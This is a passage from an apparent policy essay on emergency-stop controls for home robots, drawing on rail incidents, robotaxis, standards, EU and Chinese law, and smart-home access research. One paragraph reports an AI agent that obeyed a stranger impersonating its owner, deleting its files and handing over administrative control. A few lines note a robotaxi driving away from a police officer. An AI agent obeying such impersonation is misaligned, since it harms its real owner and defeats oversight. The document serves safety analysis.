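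At Clapham Common, the driver spoke to people in one car, and a "Driver Aware" sign on the alarm lights up once someone activates it. Perez's claim that in both cases nobody told the passengers the alarm had been received is therefore slightly too strong. But a small sign is little use to a passenger standing in a crowd several metres away.

A home robot could cause the same confusion. If it takes five seconds to lower itself after someone presses the stop, the person beside it may think the button has failed and try to wrench free. A tone or light that starts immediately would help, if people can notice it from where they are trapped.

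After the earlier incident at Holland Park, RAIB asked for a design review of the passenger alarm on that type of train. London Underground carried one out but proposed no further action (RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*). It added a scenario to drivers' training in which passengers evacuate themselves, but dropped it in 2016, before the Clapham Common driver trained. In April 2025, the rail regulator still listed two of RAIB's three recommendations from Clapham Common as open, including the one on procedures and training (Stewart, 2025, in *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common*).

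### A driverless car that anyone can block

A stranger can stop a robotaxi without pressing a button, by stepping in front of it. The car has no driver who could argue with the person or back away. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car waited, as it would for any pedestrian. She could film the men, call for help or get out, but getting out would have put her on the street with them. Waymo responded that riders can reach its support staff at any hour and that the staff can work with the police.

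Stopping was correct, because nobody would want the car to push through people on the word of an angry or frightened passenger. The case is awkward because the men, like the attacker in case B, forced a hostile stop with a safety feature that worked as designed. Removing that feature would endanger every pedestrian. A better response would keep the braking unchanged and give the passenger other help, such as a remote worker who speaks to the men through a loudspeaker, or a car that reverses when the road behind it is clear.

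California's rules have long required a two-way link between a driverless car's passengers and remote staff. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, also requires companies to staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency crews, fit each car with a voice device that crews can use to talk to a remote operator, and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's order. This gives firefighters a recognised way to get a robotaxi moved. Passengers can ask for help but can't make a blocked car move, and probably shouldn't be able to.

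Regulators can also stop a whole fleet, though usually only after someone has been hurt. In October 2023, as Perez notes, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The car had stopped after hitting her, but then set off again to pull over with her still underneath. A factory worker who has locked out a press can prevent it from being restarted, but the pedestrian had no way to keep the car still, and its software didn't detect where she was.

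A regulator can recall a fleet without taking it off the road. In December 2023, the federal safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over a driver-assistance feature. The company sent out a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed in use. A regulator that found a fault in a household robot might choose the same remedy. That would be convenient for someone who relies on the robot, but the robot would keep running with the fault until the update was installed.

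### What each remedy for misuse costs in a real emergency

People misuse public stops often enough to disrupt service. Greater Anglia, a train operator in eastern England, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, according to Perez. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each, which helps explain why operators look for ways to discourage misuse. The count leaves out genuine alarms, so we can't tell from it what share of all alarms were malicious.

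Operators can punish misuse afterwards. London's railway byelaws set a fine of up to £1,000 for stopping an escalator except in an emergency, or for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause". With a fine, the stop still works instantly for everyone. The main drawback is that an honest passenger may hesitate in a real emergency, wondering whether a burning smell counts as a reasonable cause. The 1933 train handle made this worse by printing the £5 penalty right beside the instruction to pull. ISO advises against putting any words on an emergency stop.

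A fine also depends on catching someone, and it doesn't prevent the first prank. Greater Anglia's passengers were pulling alarms maliciously about four times a week even though it was illegal.

Replacing the stop with a message to the driver prevents more of the damage, because a prank call needn't halt the train. In a real emergency, though, the person in danger has to wait for an answer, and the answer may be wrong. Someone who has heard the same complaint every week for years is likely to assume it has the usual cause. In 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate. The cause was a toxic chemical, which leaked and killed four workers.

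An old railway rule offers a partial remedy. Railway workers used to warn approaching drivers of an obstruction by clipping small explosive charges to the rail. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who ran over one had to stop, then go forward cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Perez points out that drivers therefore had to stop when communication broke down. A modern message could work the same way, with the machine going to its safest state if nobody answered within a few seconds. The driver at Clapham Common had no such default for an unanswered call. London Underground's rule book required drivers to inform both the controller and the passengers, but it gave no guidance on making the passenger announcement first when the controller couldn't be reached.

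A third approach is to require a second person's agreement before anything stops, which is roughly how California's oil refineries work. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. This makes sense because stopping a refinery in the wrong order can cause an explosion, and the operator understands the process better than, say, an electrician does. The drawback is that an employee who notices a leak may have to convince an operator who hasn't seen it.

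Waiting for a second person to decide can be as dangerous as a wrong decision. At Clapham Common, the second person only had to decide whether to open the train's doors, not whether to stop it, but the crowd had started breaking windows before the worker got an answer.

A message or a second opinion is worth the delay when carrying on is safer than stopping and the person who receives the alarm knows something that the person raising it doesn't. A train in a tunnel and a running refinery often meet both conditions, but a robot arm pressing someone's forearm against a kitchen counter meets neither. A remote worker would have to find out what was happening from a frightened seven-year-old while the arm kept pressing.

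## Stop controls on home robots: standards, laws and products

The seven-year-old in case A can free the trapped resident only if the robot has a stop that a child can find and use. Whether it has one depends on the maker, and a buyer may struggle to find out before the robot arrives.

### What a buyer gets today

Contrary Research's company profile *1X* reports that the first consumer deployments of 1X's NEO have started, which makes NEO the most useful robot to check. 1X's long published list of specifications for NEO includes details such as its battery and noise level but doesn't mention a physical stop button. NEO may still have one, but a buyer couldn't tell from the list where it is, what it halts or how to release it.

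1X describes other ways to control the robot. Its owner can speak to it to use "all features", which presumably include stopping. The owner can also manage its chores in an app and, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, can end a scheduled task there at any time. But ending a task is not the same as an emergency stop, because the robot might keep moving. If its owner ends a laundry task, for example, the robot might still put down the basket and walk back to its charger, past the person who wanted it to stop.

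Makers of research robots tend to be clearer about stop controls. Rainbow Robotics' RB-Y1, a wheeled robot with two arms, comes with a stop button and a remote stop, either of which cuts the power. In *E‑Stop Basics*, the company tells users to keep the stop within reach during all first tests, and to check that it halts the robot before anyone steers the robot remotely or lets it navigate. A family could sensibly do the same on the day a robot arrives.

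The table compares NEO with a typical robot vacuum and three robots that aren't household products. "Not listed" means the maker's specifications don't mention it.

| Robot | Physical button | Stop from a distance | How it starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | Not listed | Owner can end a task in the app; voice control | Not listed |
| Typical robot vacuum | On top, often the same button that starts it | App, often a voice assistant too | Anyone presses the button again, or the owner uses the app |
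| Hello Robot Stretch 4 | On the head | Software pause | Anyone holds the button for two seconds, or someone lifts the pause remotely |
| Rainbow RB-Y1 | Supplied with the robot | Remote stop | Someone resets the button before using the robot |
| Rainbow RBQ | On the rear; damps the joints | App button; cuts motor power | Someone releases the button and returns the robot to standing |

The vacuum's single button is convenient, but it would be a poor model for a robot with arms, because frightened people often press a button more than once, and on many vacuums the second press restarts the machine. A latching button stays down after the first press, so hitting it again doesn't restart the robot.

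A stop on a remote control, such as AgiBot's, is only useful if someone can reach the remote, and after a few months without incident it may be in a drawer.

1X presents its remote experts as help with chores, not as an emergency service, so a family shouldn't assume anyone is watching outside the sessions the owner has booked. Even during a session, the expert may not see a hand trapped behind the robot's back.

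Some robots with good stop buttons aren't certified or intended for homes. Hello Robot says that Stretch 4 lacks the certifications for consumers' homes. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) warns that, unless the documentation says otherwise, its four-legged robot Spot isn't meant for homes, or for places with children or other people who might not understand its dangers. Those other people include many guests and the person with dementia in case D. A company that sells robots to families can't ask its customers to keep all these people away, as a company that leases robots to factories can.

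### Fast blows and trapped arms

No emergency stop can protect someone from every injury. 1X lists a top speed of 8 metres a second for NEO's hands. At that speed, a hand would cross a 60-centimetre gap in:

0.6 m ÷ 8 m/s = 0.075 seconds

Nobody could see the hand coming and press a button in that time. The robot's design, including its speed limits, sensors and padding, has to protect people from a sudden blow.

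1X gives one figure for how hard such a blow might be. It lists a head injury criterion, or HIC, of less than 250. Engineers developed this measure for car crashes. It combines how sharply a head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = duration in seconds × (average acceleration in g)^2.5

One g is the acceleration due to gravity. The calculation uses whichever stretch of the impact gives the highest result. A knock that accelerates someone's head at an average of 57 g for a hundredth of a second scores about 245, just under 1X's figure of 250. That figure is reassuring because American crash-test rules allow up to 700 for a dummy in a car, but the specifications don't describe the collision 1X assumed.

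But HIC measures only blows to the head. A robot that slowly crushed someone's forearm against a counter would score close to zero. An emergency stop is most valuable in an accident like that, because the injury worsens over seconds or minutes and somebody has time to act.

1X rates NEO's motors as 95% backdrivable, meaning that someone can push a joint and turn the motor backwards without much resistance. If a stop cut the power to NEO's arm, the resident might be able to push it away, but if the motors kept holding the arm in place, the resident would have to push against them. A buyer therefore needs to know what the stop does to the arm as well as where the button is.

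### Talking to the robot, or cutting it off

A trapped person with both hands pinned can stop a robot only by voice. According to Jang and colleagues, NEO recognises when someone is addressing it, so that it listens and responds only when appropriate. This is sensible when a family is chatting over dinner, but it could delay a stop in an emergency, because a person in pain may scream "get off" without using the robot's name or looking at it.

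A safer design would treat any shouted "stop" as meant for the robot. The robot would sometimes halt when a parent shouted at a child, but that would waste only a few seconds if it could stop safely.

In case C, where the owner steers the robot from work, the partner might try to cut the connection instead. BGR reports that NEO's ears light up blue when one of the company's operators has control, so anyone in the room can see that a person is controlling it. If the same light came on when an owner was steering, it could warn the partner, but it wouldn't stop the robot.

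Unplugging the home's Wi-Fi router might not help either, because NEO also has 5G. The battery lasts about four hours, but NEO plugs itself in when it needs a charge, so the partner couldn't just wait for it to run down.

### The child without an account

Perez sets out six scenarios in which a stop fails. In one, an AI agent controls a connected oven and lets it overheat. The only person present is a child who has no account and doesn't understand the system. The child is best placed to act but has none of the permissions the stop requires. The system also has no mechanical stop like the red button on an escalator.

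Case A has the same problem if the robot's only stop is in the owner's app. Even a seven-year-old who was good with phones couldn't get past the passcode. An adult who knew the house could turn off the oven at the circuit breaker, but that wouldn't stop a robot running on a battery.

Companies have good reason to put controls behind an account, because otherwise strangers could use them. Perez describes an AI agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges. One lesson Perez draws is that an agent should verify who is issuing a stop command and whether that person is entitled to issue it.

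That rule is reasonable for a software agent that anyone online can contact, but it would be a mistake for a button on a kitchen robot. The shutdown was probably the least harmful of the three things the stranger obtained. Deleting files and transferring control need a password most. A home robot could ask for identification before giving someone new powers over it, but stop for anyone standing next to it without asking.

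The child still needs to recognise the danger, which is easy when a robot's arm is pressing on someone who is crying out but may not be when an oven is overheating. A button that works without an account doesn't solve that problem, although a smoke alarm might.

### What was missing when AI systems hurt people

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study whether anyone stopped harmful AI systems in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

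In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 were usually stopped by an institution, such as a company withdrawing its product or an agency suspending a permit. Only 32 were stopped by a technical cutoff within the system. Institutional action can protect other households later, but it is far too slow to help someone whose arm is already trapped.

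For the incidents without a stop, the models also judged whether one had been possible:

- In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it.
- In 506, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use.
- In 126, somebody would have had to build the technology first.

Every case could, in principle, have been stopped. Overall, the missing element was usually legal. But of the 64 cases of physical harm in which a stop was possible but absent, 51 (about 80%) lacked the technology.

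Only nine of those 51 cases involved robots, so they don't prove that robots need more buttons. Eighteen involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. Fifteen involved vehicles, and the other nine involved various systems, including navigation apps and missile defence.

In 2016, a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruising. Perez says the robot didn't stop because it couldn't detect the hazard in real time. Better detection would have let it make a protective stop, which needs no human action, so the missing technology wasn't necessarily a button. An emergency stop within a parent's reach might also have helped, but the study didn't examine that separately.

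The robot resumed its patrol once the path was clear, and nothing in Perez's account suggests that the child's family had any say in the restart. The mall docked its robots within days. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In both cases, a stopped machine started moving again without the agreement of the person with the most reason to keep it still.

The 80% figure for physical harm has other weaknesses. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and has no measure of how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. On the broader question of whether a stop had been feasible, they agreed in about 60% of cases. Perez reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 for this question, a score that is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced agreement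 in about 41% of cases:

(0.60 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.32

The models therefore did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents, and a stop that prevented an injury is unlikely to be reported. The study is a reason to take missing stop technology seriously, but nine robots are too few to show how often a better button would have prevented an injury.

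### ISO's standard for service robots

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, does not cover home robots. They fall under ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014 and deals with personal care robots. ISO is revising it under the title *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* and widening it to include robots for professional and commercial use. It will still exclude industrial and medical robots.

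National standards bodies voted on a draft of the revised standard between August and November 2024. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase, so manufacturers couldn't yet use it as a published standard.

The 2024 draft addresses several of the problems in the four cases. It has clauses on stopping functions, braking, and start and restart interlocks, which prevent a robot from starting until certain conditions are met. It also has a clause on moving the robot in an emergency. This matters when a robot has stopped in a doorway or on top of someone, where it can still do harm. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, so many adults could drag it aside if its joints were loose, but a child probably couldn't.

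Another clause covers multiple command devices. In a home, these might be the owner's phone, a partner's phone and a remote operator's console. ISO will need to ensure that a start command from one device can't cancel a stop from another. Otherwise, if the partner in case C pressed stop on one phone, the owner could override it by pressing start on the other.

The clause on protection against unauthorised use is harder to apply in a home than in a shop or hospital, where the operator can usually decide which staff are authorised. In case C, the person misusing the robot is its authorised user, and the partner who needs to stop it may have no account. If a designer treated stopping as a form of use, the protection would prevent a partner without an account from stopping the robot.

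ISO may still change the draft's requirements before publication. Even afterwards, the standard would be voluntary unless a law or a contract required it.

In North America, another voluntary standard, UL 3300, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including consumer products. Certification can give buyers some confidence that an outside body has examined the robot, but the mark on the box doesn't show guests where the stop control is.

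### Does European law require a button?

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Like the directive it replaces, it requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Jang and colleagues say that 1X will start expanding beyond the United States that year, so the regulation could affect NEO.

It isn't clear whether the rule will apply to NEO. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment law. NEO communicates by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, so it should count as radio equipment. The exclusion would then depend on whether a humanoid is a "household appliance".

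In its guide to the older directive, the European Commission used the term for housekeeping equipment such as washing machines and vacuum cleaners. A robot sold to fold laundry and tidy shelves looks rather like this equipment, but one sold to lift people out of bed doesn't, and a robot that does both would be hard to classify. It would be odd if a maker could avoid the emergency stop rule by advertising the laundry folding but not the lifting.

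The ISO draft includes an annex that relates its requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which suggests that ISO expects the regulation to apply to at least some service robots. The draft also covers commercial robots, so the annex doesn't show whether the regulation applies to home robots. A robot excluded from the regulation would still have to meet the safety requirements of the radio equipment law, but that law doesn't specifically require an emergency stop.

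The EU's AI Act may not help either. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". As passed in 2024, the Act generally treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 14 would therefore usually not apply to a home robot whose maker is allowed to assess its safety alone. The high-risk rules for AI in products also haven't taken effect yet.

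If Article 14 did apply, the maker would have to build in the stop, but nobody in the family would have a legal duty to oversee the robot. The Act gives duties to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A home-care company that brought a robot into someone's house would be a deployer, but a son who bought the same robot for his mother would not. That seems fair to the son, who has no training, but it makes the physical design of the stop more important.

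Perez criticises Article 14 for requiring that people be able to stop a system without specifying who may order the stop or what evidence they need. The lack of an evidence rule may be harmless for a robot's emergency stop, since factory standards don't require evidence either. Failing to specify who may order the stop is more serious, because a maker could fit a stop that only the account holder can operate and argue that it had complied.

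Other laws do little to fill the gap. Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, standards and company policies, and found that only seven make some kind of stop a binding requirement. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four cover measures such as suspending a service, which might not halt a robot that runs its AI on board.

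### China's two kinds of off switch

China's industry ministry is considering nine mandatory standards for humanoids. The best-known proposal, part of the ethics standard, would require a one-click control for turning off a robot's emotional mode, not its movement (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The ministry wants to limit "excessive emotional companionship" and keep robots from encouraging people to depend on them.

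Turning off a robot's emotional mode might make it stop acting like a friend, but it wouldn't make it let go of someone's arm. If a robot has both an emotional switch and an emergency stop, they should look and feel very different. Someone who hit the emotional switch by mistake in an emergency might hear the robot's voice change and think the stop was working.

Zhou and Zhang's ethics proposal would also require users to actively confirm intimate contact with the robot, which would be useful for a robot that washes or dresses people. In case D, though, the person might agree to the robot's support at the bedroom door and no longer understand it halfway down the hall. Even with consent at the start, the robot needs a safe way to let go when someone withdraws that consent.

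The other eight proposals are closer to ordinary product safety and, according to Stan, cover subjects ranging from electrical and mechanical safety to chargers, encryption and data recording. An emergency stop requirement would fit naturally under mechanical safety. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard, which they would have to follow themselves. They know their robots well, but they also have an interest in keeping the requirements cheap to meet.

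China's science ministry has separately issued ethical guidelines for robot research and development. People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should provide for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations when necessary. Suspending and adjusting are different powers, and a household might want to give them to different people. A visiting child should be able to suspend the robot's movement, but perhaps not to take over its arms.

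## Who has a claim to stop a robot at home

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify who may order a stop, so the makers of home robots will largely decide. A factory designer has an easy answer, because anyone near a machine may press its button. At home, people can claim the same power on at least five grounds:

- Exposure: the robot could injure them.
- Ownership: they bought the robot or hold its account.
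- Legal responsibility: they answer for someone else's safety, as a parent, guardian or paid carer does.
- Competence: they can judge whether stopping will help.
- Necessity: nobody else is able to act.

The grounds favour different people in cases A, C and D:

| Ground | Case A: trapped forearm | Case C: robot used to confine a partner | Case D: person with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The resident, who can't reach the button | The partner at home | The person the robot is holding |
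| Ownership | Not the child | The partner steering from work | Perhaps a relative |
| Legal responsibility | Nobody who is free to help | Neither partner | A guardian or carer |
| Competence | The resident, who can't reach the button | Both partners | A carer, if one is awake |
| Necessity | The child | The partner at home | The person, if they are alone |

### Why ownership is not enough

An owner has good reasons to decide which chores a robot does and who may steer it. But owning a robot doesn't entitle anyone to keep it pressed against another person's body. If only owners could stop a robot, the child in case A would have to leave the resident trapped, and the partner in case C would need permission from the person steering the robot.

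*Respectful Things* (2026), a paper on how smart devices should treat the people around them, argues that a device owes anyone near it a basic level of respect, which takes priority over the respect it owes its owner. The paper concedes that buyers may not want to give up control. But letting guests use a stop button takes little control away from buyers, because a guest who can interrupt a chore such as laundry still can't tell the robot what to do.

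Giving a robot commands is different from stopping it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for the social skills of home robots, tests whether a robot responds differently to different people. For example, a robot shouldn't give a delivery person a tour of the house. But if it rolls onto the delivery person's foot, it should stop for them as quickly as it would for its owner.

### How one person comes to control a smart home

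Unless makers plan otherwise, whoever sets up a robot will probably come to control it. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls the people who introduce new functions to a smart home "pilot users" and everyone else in the household "passenger users". Pilot users often end up with more control over the devices than passenger users do.

For *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 46 parents and children. Fathers more often configured the devices, while mothers more often adjusted them from day to day. One mother had to use her husband's phone to change the air conditioning schedule. "He's the one who introduced it, so he is in control," she said. Another father sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice in the morning, and she thought the voice assistant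 was broken. If someone disabled a robot's stop in the same way, the rest of the family might not find out until an emergency.

Control can also be uneven by accident. In one family, the voice assistant understood an eight-year-old boy best and his mother worst. His sister noticed that it sometimes failed to respond when she spoke too quickly or was hoarse. A frightened person may well speak quickly or hoarsely too, so a robot meant to stop for anyone's voice might stop for only some of the family.

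Apps can also fail. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues surveyed 43 smart-home owners for *Control in Context* (2026). Of these, 65% had owned a device that didn't work as intended, and a third reported connection failures. When apps and voice commands failed, people often went back to the controls on the device itself, but they can't do this if the device has none.

Paid carers may have even less say over a robot than the owner's family does. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK about smart cameras and speakers for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. The workers mostly described themselves as bystanders in their employers' homes, with little or no control over their privacy. Several felt unable to object because they might lose their job or visa. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in Jordan, where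 employers and heads of household decide which devices enter the home and how people use them.

A carer in that position might hesitate to stop a robot even if the manual allowed it, for fear of complaints about unfinished chores. A home-care contract could help by promising that nobody will punish a carer for stopping a robot in good faith.

Most of this evidence comes from lights, cameras and speakers, which can't physically trap a person as a robot could. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot, reports that research on access control for home robots is scarce and suggests that strict industrial controls may not be practical in a home.

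### What access people would give children and guests

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 425 people in the United States about who should be able to use smart-home functions. Each participant considered a single function, such as playing music or switching a robot mower on and off, and decided whether each of six people should have access to it. On average, 93.5% would always allow a spouse, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for an eight-year-old and 0.7% for a neighbour. Most (69.4%) would never allow the eight-year-old.

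The paper therefore suggests that, by default, children of primary school age should never use these functions without supervision. If a robot maker applied this default to the stop, the child in case A couldn't use it. But the survey doesn't show that parents would want that. It treated switching a mower on and off as one function, so parents who feared that a child would start the blades couldn't choose to let the child only stop them. The survey is also eight years old, and only about 19 people considered each function.

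People seem more relaxed about guests when a control is simple and nearby. The same survey found broad support for letting anyone in the house adjust the lights. In *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020), respondents imagined a home whose system relied on the residents' phones, and chose how to give guests access. About 37% would make the system usable without a phone, while only 11% would pair the guests' phones with it. A button on the robot's body suits the first group because it needs no phone, and the owner doesn't have to decide in advance which guests to trust.

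Parents may want to restrict what a robot does with their children. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of attitudes to social robots in the home, participants who worried about children's use asked for parental controls more than any other feature, mainly to manage the data the robot collected. A maker that offers such controls should check that a child who is locked out of the robot's commands can still stop it.

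In *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*, Malkin, Luo and colleagues propose letting someone in the house start using a device without asking, so that not every permission has to be settled beforehand. The app then notifies the existing users, who can object. In surveys of 604 people, around a fifth preferred this approach to existing methods, and almost two-fifths preferred it for some uses, such as reviewing data from cameras and locks.

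This approach suits stopping a robot better than most other uses of smart devices, because a person can press first and explain later, and a mistaken stop usually does little harm. Malkin and colleagues warn that their approach fails in abusive relationships, where the prospect of discovery may not deter anyone. An abusive owner could also learn from a notification who pressed the button.

### The person who sees the danger first

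Exposure to a robot's movements is a much better basis for the right to stop it than ownership, because the exposed person is the one who could be hurt if it keeps moving. Han and colleagues used a similar test when they generated household scenes for their benchmark. They counted everyone the robot's decision would materially affect as a stakeholder, and left out residents it wouldn't affect.

The person a home robot could hurt can easily be a child. In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, Ulanoff (2026) describes a video in which a humanoid accidentally kicks a child in the chest, and argues for keeping robots away from children until the robots are safe. That would be sensible at a public demonstration, but it is hard for a family whose robot works in the kitchen.

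However, the seven-year-old in case A can't claim authority on the basis of exposure, since the arm is pressing on someone else. The first person to notice a danger is often not the person in it. In one of the Taiwanese families, a father left a pan drying over a low flame and forgot about it. The stove burned all night. In the morning his daughter asked why there was still a flame, and her mother turned it off. If the mother had been out, the girl would have needed to turn it off herself.

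A rule based on necessity would cover both children, but it would give people a reason to wait. The child in case A would have to work out whether an adult was coming. Two adults in the same room might each assume the other was better placed to act, as some riders who walked past the man on the escalator at Davis station may have done.

It would be simpler to let anyone beside a robot stop it if they think someone is in danger. The person the robot is touching should be able to stop it just because they don't want to be touched, even if no one is in danger.

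### Dancers, robot arms and someone else's button

Judging danger is harder when a robot is supposed to touch people, since contact is no longer a sign that something has gone wrong. In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) explored this with professional dancers with disabilities, some of whom wore prostheses. Over five three-day workshops, the team tried several robots and settled on a pair of connected arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and another responded to the second arm, which copied the first. Two other team members watched, each with an emergency stop button for one of the arms.

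In one dance, the responding dancer turned away from the arm and crouched beneath it, and the arm swung down and touched their back. The person holding the button looked distressed and nearly pressed it, but decided to trust the dancer. The dancer later described the improvisation as one of their nicest moments with the robot.

In the same workshop, somebody did press a button after the team accidentally played a recording from one robot arm on the other. A dancer was leaning back on cushions with their prostheses off. The dancer drew in their arms and glanced at the button holder. The software operator made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody gave a spoken warning. About nine seconds after the dancer's first reaction, the robot arm came close to their thigh, and the button holder stopped it. She said "sorry" and explained afterwards that she hadn't been sure she had pressed the button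 properly. The cushions, which the team had added for safety, may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

The team then discussed whether a robotics expert or a dance expert should hold the button. A roboticist might realise sooner that the arm was following the wrong recording, while a dancer might be better at telling whether another dancer was taking a risk on purpose. Benford and colleagues conclude that the button holder needs to distinguish deliberate risks from ones the dancer hasn't noticed. In their workshops, this depended on knowing both the dancers and the robots.

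This is a good standard for choosing someone to watch over another person, but a poor reason to give only the watcher a button. The resting dancer had the most to lose and had started to react well before the watcher pressed the button. With a second button within reach, the dancer might have stopped the arm earlier. The paper describes only three episodes, which the team picked from 60 video clips, so it can't show which kind of expert makes fewer mistakes.

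The team also tried not to overprotect the dancers because of their disabilities, and treated them as skilled professionals learning to use new equipment. Overprotection is a concern at home too. A nervous relative who stops the robot whenever it touches a disabled person could deprive that person of help or of something they enjoy. A mistaken stop does little harm if the disabled person can restart the robot as soon as they are ready. The household needs to deal with anyone who keeps interrupting, but taking away the button would be dangerous.

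### Refusing a machine's touch

Unlike the dancer, who wanted contact that worried an onlooker, the person with dementia in case D refuses contact that an onlooker may think they need. One argument for letting only competent people stop the robot is that a carer probably understands the danger of a fall better than the person does.

But somebody would then have to decide who is competent, and the robot would have to enforce the decision. A test strict enough to exclude the person in case D would probably exclude young children too, and perhaps anyone who was panicking. A confused person who says the robot's grip is painful may be right, and the people excluded by the test may be the least able to explain what is wrong when a robot hurts them.

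Pressing a stop also differs from making a medical decision, because people can object to a hand on their arm without proving that they have weighed the risk of a fall. Designers should make that objection safe to honour, for instance by having the robot's arm stay in place as a rail.

The best argument for a competence test is that repeated stops can do harm even if each one is safe. Someone who stops the robot every night may not reach the toilet in time, or may try to walk there alone. This harm is serious, but it justifies changing how the robot helps rather than disabling the button. The robot could walk alongside without holding the person, or fetch a carer.

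A home robot could also ask for confirmation before it moves. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, often wanted this. It works less well for someone who can't follow the question and who may need a human carer at night instead.

Legal responsibility can give more people a claim to stop a robot. A guardian or carer may have a duty to step in when a robot is hurting someone, so they need a stop they can reach. But because the duty is to protect that person, it gives them no reason to take away the person's own stop.

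### Remote operators, makers and police

A remote operator should be able to stop the robot because they are moving it. The household may not always know when an operator is connected. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, offered participants a robot that a hired professional controls remotely and can log in to whenever it is switched on. No remote user, including the operator, should be able to release a stop that someone made in the room, even if the scene looks harmless on a screen.

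A maker that can disable a robot through software has a weaker claim to stop it in the middle of a task. The company may know about a defect that nobody in the house could notice, but it probably doesn't know whether the robot is holding a person. Unless the danger is immediate, the maker's command should let the robot put down any object or person it is carrying before shutting it down and keeping it off. The family should also know in advance when the company may use this power. Otherwise the company might disable a robot over a late payment, even if someone depends on it.

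Police officers in the room can press the button like anyone else. They have less need to stop robots from a distance, and doing so would be riskier, since they wouldn't know what the robot was doing and someone could pose as an officer. But if someone is steering a robot remotely to trap or hurt a person, the police would need the maker to cut off the remote user's access.

California requires robotaxi companies to staff a telephone line for emergency crews, and robot makers could run a similar one. The maker would have to know which robot the caller meant. Stan reports that China's draft ethics standard includes tamper-proof IDs, which might help with that.

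### Stopping one robot or withdrawing a fleet

Stopping one robot is a very different power from withdrawing every robot of that model. A child can see that a robot's arm is crushing someone, and has only seconds to act. A fault that affects one robot in ten thousand may go unnoticed in any single home, so the decision to withdraw a model has to rest on reports from many homes. Withdrawal also affects people whose robots are working well.

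A withdrawal can affect more people than anyone intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

A robot maker could have the same problem if it didn't know which robots contained a faulty motor. Most customers could do their own laundry for three weeks, but someone who relies on a robot to get out of bed would need a replacement on the first morning. The maker should therefore keep a voluntary list of customers who need warning and other help before a withdrawal. It might also be able to disable only the dangerous function, such as lifting.

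A regulator or maker should make this decision, and should have to present its evidence. Use of the red button on a single robot should not be limited to regulators and makers, or require evidence.

### Who may halt, restart and change the rules

One of the Taiwanese mothers asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" This is hard to answer for ordinary commands, because one person may want the robot to clean the kitchen while another wants it to leave. It is much easier for stops, because two people who both press the button don't contradict each other. If one person says "stop" and another says "go", the robot should stop.

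The powers can therefore narrow as they become more dangerous to misuse:

1. Halting motion: anyone beside the robot may do this, at any age and without an account or a reason. The owner, a remote operator and the maker may also do it from elsewhere, provided that the robot reaches a safe state.
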